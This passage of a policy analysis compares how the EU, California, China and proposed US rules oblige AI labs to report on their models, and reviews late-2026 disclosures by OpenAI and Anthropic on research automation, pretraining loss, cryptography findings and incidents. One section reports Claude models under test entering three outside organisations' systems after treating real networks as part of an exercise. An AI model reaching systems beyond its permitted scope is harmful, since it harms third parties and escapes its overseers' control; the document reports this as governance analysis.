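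| It assesses the catastrophic risk of using a new model internally | Yes, in its next summary | Only if the model is headed for the European market | No |
| It releases a new model | Yes, in a public report | Yes, in a confidential report | No, but it may offer early access |

The theft of a model's weights is probably the event that American counterintelligence officers would most want to hear about, but the office that labs must promptly report it to is in Brussels. US federal law does require companies listed on a stock exchange to tell investors about a material cyber security incident within four business days, but privately owned labs have no such duty.

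The federal government could get some of this information second-hand. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may send it incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. The provision doesn't mention summaries of risk from internal use, which may be the most interesting documents the state holds, so California would need another legal basis to share them. The European Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

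American agencies could also try to read the AI Office's files without permission. The office belongs to a foreign body, so the restrictions on spying on American companies don't protect it in the same way. Rules would still limit what the agencies could do with information about OpenAI or Anthropic. Spying on an ally to learn what an American company had told it would be absurd when the government could ask the company. China's intelligence services would not hesitate to spy on the office, and each new office that holds these reports gives them another target.

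The EU and California don't necessarily know more than the US federal government despite these legal rights, because CAISI's tests can reveal things that no company summary would. But if a lab stopped cooperating, the federal government would have no AI law to invoke. It could still use the Defense Production Act, so its reliance on labs' cooperation is partly a choice.

### China's filing rules

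China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes nearly any popular chatbot. Officials may also require the company to explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

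The assessment mostly tests the model's answers. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including challenges to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers would draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. A separate set of questions tested whether the model refused those it should refuse.

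The Chinese state therefore learns a good deal about a model's training data and political reliability before the public can use it. It learns much less from this process about the size of the lab's computing clusters, how far AI has automated the lab's research, or the model's skill at hacking, which the political questions don't test.

The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so DeepSeek or Moonshot can have a powerful internal model for months without filing anything. Beijing can still find out about it, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese lab would find it very hard to refuse a request. As long as officials think to ask, Beijing needs a reporting rule less than Washington does.

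Filing is also somewhat useful to foreign analysts, who can easily spot unfamiliar developers in the regulator's published lists of approved services and the companies behind them. But Beijing learns almost nothing from the rules about American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't sell their models in mainland China.

### A proposal to disclose how AI builds AI

None of these laws requires a lab to measure how much of its research AI does and report the result regularly. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that the US government require this, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026) had described in August how such a rule could work.

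The August blueprint would cover any lab that had started training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The lab would send the government a confidential quarterly report, with figures that an auditor could check and an account of how well humans were overseeing the automated work. If something material changed between reports, the lab would have four business days to report it. The government would publish combined figures once a year and could order an outside examination if it had cause for concern.

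The proposal closes the largest gap in the June order because its reporting requirement doesn't depend on a model's release. ARI defines deployment to include a lab's use of its own models, and argues that a model can become dangerous in internal use before customers see it. A lab that kept its best model in-house to speed up research would have to report the effect within about three months, and any sudden jump within days.

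Besides requiring reports, the blueprint would have the government set minimum safety standards and send examiners to each lab, much as the Federal Reserve keeps supervisors at the largest banks. The government could halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The government might learn more from the examiners than from the quarterly reports, since examiners could notice things a lab had not thought to mention.

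### Cost, leaks and useless paperwork

Cost is the weakest objection to mandatory reporting, at least for the biggest labs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that a high compute threshold affects only a few companies, once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost little compared with training the model. Inconsistent rules are more of a nuisance, because a lab may have to check one serious incident against three different definitions and then file reports in California, New York and the EU by different deadlines. A single federal report that the states accepted would cost less than the present arrangement.

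Leaks are a more serious worry. A report describing how a lab automates its research would interest foreign intelligence services, and a state emergency office is probably easier to break into than the NSA. California restricts access to the internal-use summaries and exempts them from public records requests. A statement that AI completes half of a lab's research tasks would help a rival government judge the lab's progress but not copy its methods. The lab also already holds all of this on computers that spies can attack, a point Toner made to the Senate about safety information. Giving the government a copy adds some risk, though less if the report is short.

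The strongest objection is that reports would tell analysts little, because companies write most of the disclosures themselves. Safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Moses says that labs' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important incidents.

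It is also unclear what a lab should count as AI improving itself. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether this includes an engineer using a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline, or an agent running experiments and picking the best results. Lorica raises this as an objection to proposals to pause such work, where the answer would determine what is illegal. The ambiguity is less of a problem for a reporting rule, because a lab can report the two activities separately and let officials decide which matters.

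Even an accurate number can mislead. Suppose that AI takes over 90 percent of a lab's coding and does it almost instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The effect on the lab's research depends on how much of its time went on coding:

**Speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of research time spent coding × share of coding that AI takes over)**

If coding took up 30 percent of the researchers' time, their work becomes about 1.4 times as fast, and if it took up 80 percent, about 3.6 times. A lab could truthfully report "90 percent of code" in both cases. Officials would need several measures, collected the same way each quarter, to see whether progress was accelerating. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of a federal blueprint from OpenAI. It thought the blueprint presented its obligations as a list when they were really a sequence with unstated prerequisites.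 For example, officials can't usefully compare two labs' reports until the labs measure the same things.

Outside checks are the best answer to most of this. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the figures. Faking the use of 100,000 chips would be harder than writing a reassuring statement, although a company could still argue about which projects count as safety research. The measurements seem feasible, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures of this kind.

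Imperfect reports can still be useful if officials treat them as a starting point. An official who reads that a lab's use of compute for research has doubled in a quarter can ask why, even if the report doesn't explain it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that up-to-date information from developers would let policymakers design more targeted rules. A report also commits the company to an account that evidence from a tester, a whistleblower or a subpoena may later contradict.

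### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could pass a federal law that preempts, or overrides, the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply wherever federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. A secret defence contract might therefore already keep some information from California's government.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an Act of Congress. Moses reported on 17 November 2026 that the task force was targeting California's laws, but the same report listed SB 53 as still in force.

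The Senate was working on a federal framework in September, when ARI (2026) and other groups urged its leaders not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. A bill from earlier in the year would have had the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) calls for a special committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, which suggests that the Center has little confidence in the existing committees.

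Preemption could leave the federal government better or worse informed. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, the federal government would lose the reports that California can forward and the protection for employees who contact federal officials, while the EU would keep all its rights. If Congress required labs to report to a federal agency, the federal government would have its own right to the information. ARI proposes a compromise in which a lab that meets the federal rules has also met any state rule that requires the same or less, and states may still require more. SB 53 already allows something similar for incident reports, since the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule, even one that sends the reports only to the federal government.

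## What OpenAI and Anthropic chose to reveal in the second half of 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures on how much of their research was done by AI, which no law requires labs to report. In the same half-year, they told the US government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They also disclosed publicly that models under test had got into other organisations' computers. Outsiders could have discovered very little of this on their own.

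### How much of the research AI agents do

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

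OpenAI followed this on 18 November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimated how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents may not explain all of the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have learned which jobs to hand over. This could matter a lot, because the agents were much better at some jobs than at others. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, which means running finished models. Suppose that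 researchers delegated only these two jobs and the agents never improved:

One-fifth checks: 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%

Four-fifths checks: 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 68%

The overall success rate would nearly double anyway. The real shift was probably much smaller, but only OpenAI has the records to measure it.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent, because Anthropic measured a share of all its work and OpenAI measured success on the tasks it delegated. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure, and in September OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. Even so, officials would learn more about research automation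 from these posts than from any report that current law requires.

Satellites are no substitute for this kind of disclosure, as an episode in OpenAI's September post shows. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure computers. The following week, the computing it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. But researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. By those figures, total computing for reinforcement learning dropped by only about 2 percent, so measuring the heat from OpenAI's data centres would not have revealed that it had sharply cut back work on its most advanced model.

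### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Labs build a model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In the second, labs use reinforcement learning and similar methods to train it to solve problems and be helpful. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do the same for every token in a long text:

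**Loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)**

If the model gave "chocolate" a 50 percent chance, that token adds 0.69 to the average, but if it gave 90 percent, the token adds only 0.11. A lower loss therefore means better predictions. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the test losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column is e^−loss, a kind of average of the probability that the model gave to the right token.

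| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, then worked out how fast the loss was falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year:

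0.156 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 7.1

OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 at the earlier rate, but would need less than one year at the later rate. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so the result doesn't depend on that model.

An outside government couldn't have done this calculation without OpenAI's figures, though a spy could have learned the result from one internal chart. Satellite images can help estimate how many chips a lab has, but the loss also depends on the lab's data and methods. Testing the finished product doesn't reveal the loss either, because OpenAI sells its models only after the second stage of training and keeps the test code private.

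The sevenfold figure is so high partly because OpenAI's early rate was low, after years in which its pretraining had barely improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that the jump fits what people in the industry already knew: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model in March that its president described as two years of research coming together. If so, part of the acceleration was catching up and may not last.

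The measurement may also be slightly off. Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later speed-up look too large. OpenAI also admitted that the sample of code was small.

Broader indexes of model capabilities, including Epoch AI's, did not show a matching break. METR suggested on 5 December that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis. A government that tested only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

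### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki wanted labs to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to stay below each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

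Loss does not capture what a model learns in the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Anthropic's evidence, which includes OpenAI's models and scores them on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
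| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but only the third-best score. Officials who relied on loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Kaplan also warned that labs could manipulate the loss figure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

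Anthropic's charts also showed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic was selling. The charts give outsiders at least a rough idea of how good Anthropic's best internal model is.

At about the same time, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would take at least 45 times that amount, so an analyst who assumed that a frontier lab fills its biggest site with one training run would have greatly overestimated the compute used. The threshold in Biden's order was also 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's still is. If McCandlish was counting the later stages of training too, most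 of those models fall outside California's definition.

### Who knew about the cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic dated their discovery of the weaknesses only to "recent months", when researchers at each company were testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer, "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies wrote that they had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

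*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

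At some point in the autumn, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it's unclear whether every lab complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

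On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, first told the public that "American SI companies" (SI stands for Super Intelligence) had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The public officially learned which companies were involved three days later.

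The US government had also briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC too saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is stronger support than the companies' own word, but it published no evidence that anyone else could examine.

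| Fact | US government | Britain's NCSC | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had found weaknesses | Before December, after warnings from the labs that began in the summer | By early December | 2 December |
| The finders were OpenAI and Anthropic | When the labs reported | Not known | 5 December |
| Which algorithms the weaknesses affect | Presumably when the labs reported | Presumably, at least in part | Still undisclosed |
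| When the labs found them | Whatever the labs told it | Not known | Still undisclosed |

The last row matters for judging the labs. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) separates the companies' claims that readers can check from those they must take on trust. Their claim to have acted "promptly" belongs in the second group, because the companies are withholding the dates. They may have called the NSA the same afternoon or a month later. If they waited, a spy inside either company could have told a foreign government first.

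No AI law required either company to report a mathematical discovery. The NSA, the government's code-breaking agency, depended on two companies choosing to call it about an urgent matter in its own field. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that's right, Washington knows more about some internal models than its published arrangements suggest, but VandeHei names no models or sources.

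If a government asks for a pause whenever a lab volunteers information, labs may also volunteer less. The three companies don't seem to resent this episode, since VandeHei reports that they welcomed the NSA's public warning. But another lab with a valuable line of research might finish it before telling anyone.

### Incidents that a lab had not noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in late July, Anthropic reviewed its own test records. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the company found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

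Anthropic could not have told anyone about these cases in May because it had the records but had not examined them, much like Google with Linwei Ding's uploads, and so didn't know about the cases. Stricter reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped much. In California and New York, the reporting period begins only when a company learns of an incident, so a company doesn't have to report incidents it never looks for.

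The number of incidents a lab discloses is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is. By early August Anthropic had reported more of these cases than OpenAI, perhaps only because it had searched its old records more carefully. A lab may have reported no incidents because it had none or because it didn't look for them.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for cases of its own, which is a good argument for publishing incidents. If OpenAI had told only the US government, and no official had passed on the warning, Anthropic might never have found its three cases, and the three organisations might not have known about them either.

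### What rivals learn from published figures

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. By 6:35 the next morning in Beijing, the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 had published *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on Kaplan's charts that highlighted the three unreleased models and their dates and reported McCandlish's remark about compute.

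Knowing when Anthropic's staff first had the models would help Beijing work out the true lag between American and Chinese labs. If the chart gives those dates, Anthropic has published part of what Beijing would otherwise need spies to find out.

McCandlish's remark may be worth even more. On the assumptions used earlier for Horinger, Huawei's three working buildings there could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. Chinese labs have now learned from Anthropic that most of its 2026 models needed less than that, so they know that better methods could take them a long way on the chips they have. They still don't know Anthropic's methods, but the hint would help a lab decide whether to spend its money on smuggled chips or on researchers.

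Washington received the same information at the same time, unless the companies had briefed it privately. Publication therefore leaves neither government ahead, which is an improvement for a home government that was behind.

### Publication, confidential reports and auditors

A company can also tell only the government, or let an independent auditor look at its records.

| Way of disclosing | Who learns | Who can check it | Main weakness |
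|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone, including rival governments | Any expert, using whatever the company released | The company leaves out anything too sensitive or embarrassing |
| Confidential report to government | Officials, and anyone they choose to tell | Officials, if they have the skill and the access | Other labs can't learn from it, and spies gain another target |
| Independent auditor | The auditor, and the public if the company agrees | The auditor, using internal records | Readers have to trust the auditor, and the company controls access |

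Publishing the figures let outsiders find problems quickly. Within two weeks of Pachocki's post, METR had calculated the acceleration, commenters had proposed a more ordinary explanation for it, and a competitor had used OpenAI's models to argue against the proposed limit. Officials reading the same figures in a confidential file would have had to work all this out themselves.

Secrecy made more sense for the cryptography. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers before anyone had time to switch to the new standards, and the two labs don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. But partial disclosure also left people who rely on cryptography guessing whether theirs was affected. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 percent on the day of the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, although the companies had not mentioned the mathematics that protects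 it.

METR has already tried something like the third approach at Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of this. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot follow the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

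The redactions matter because people disagree about what caused Anthropic's progress to speed up. After the assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that public benchmark scores showed Anthropic's progress roughly doubling in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's had doubled in much the same way in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. On this view, Anthropic may have made the same advance later, and AI assistance would explain much less of the speedup. Internal evidence could help settle the question, but the public hasn't seen enough of it.

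Redaction also doesn't hide everything. A commenter on *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and guessed from one unnamed model's timing and score that it belonged to the Mythos family. A foreign intelligence service could do the same more carefully and with more information for comparison.

The best way to report the pace of research is probably for labs to publish a few simple measures and have an auditor check them against the labs' records. Rival governments would learn the pace but not the methods, and the home government would not have to take the company's word. The outside auditors promised under the September accord could do this if the labs give them enough access. They could also search for incidents that a lab has missed, but they would need time to go through the raw test records, because an auditor who read only Anthropic's own incident reports in June would have found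 nothing wrong.
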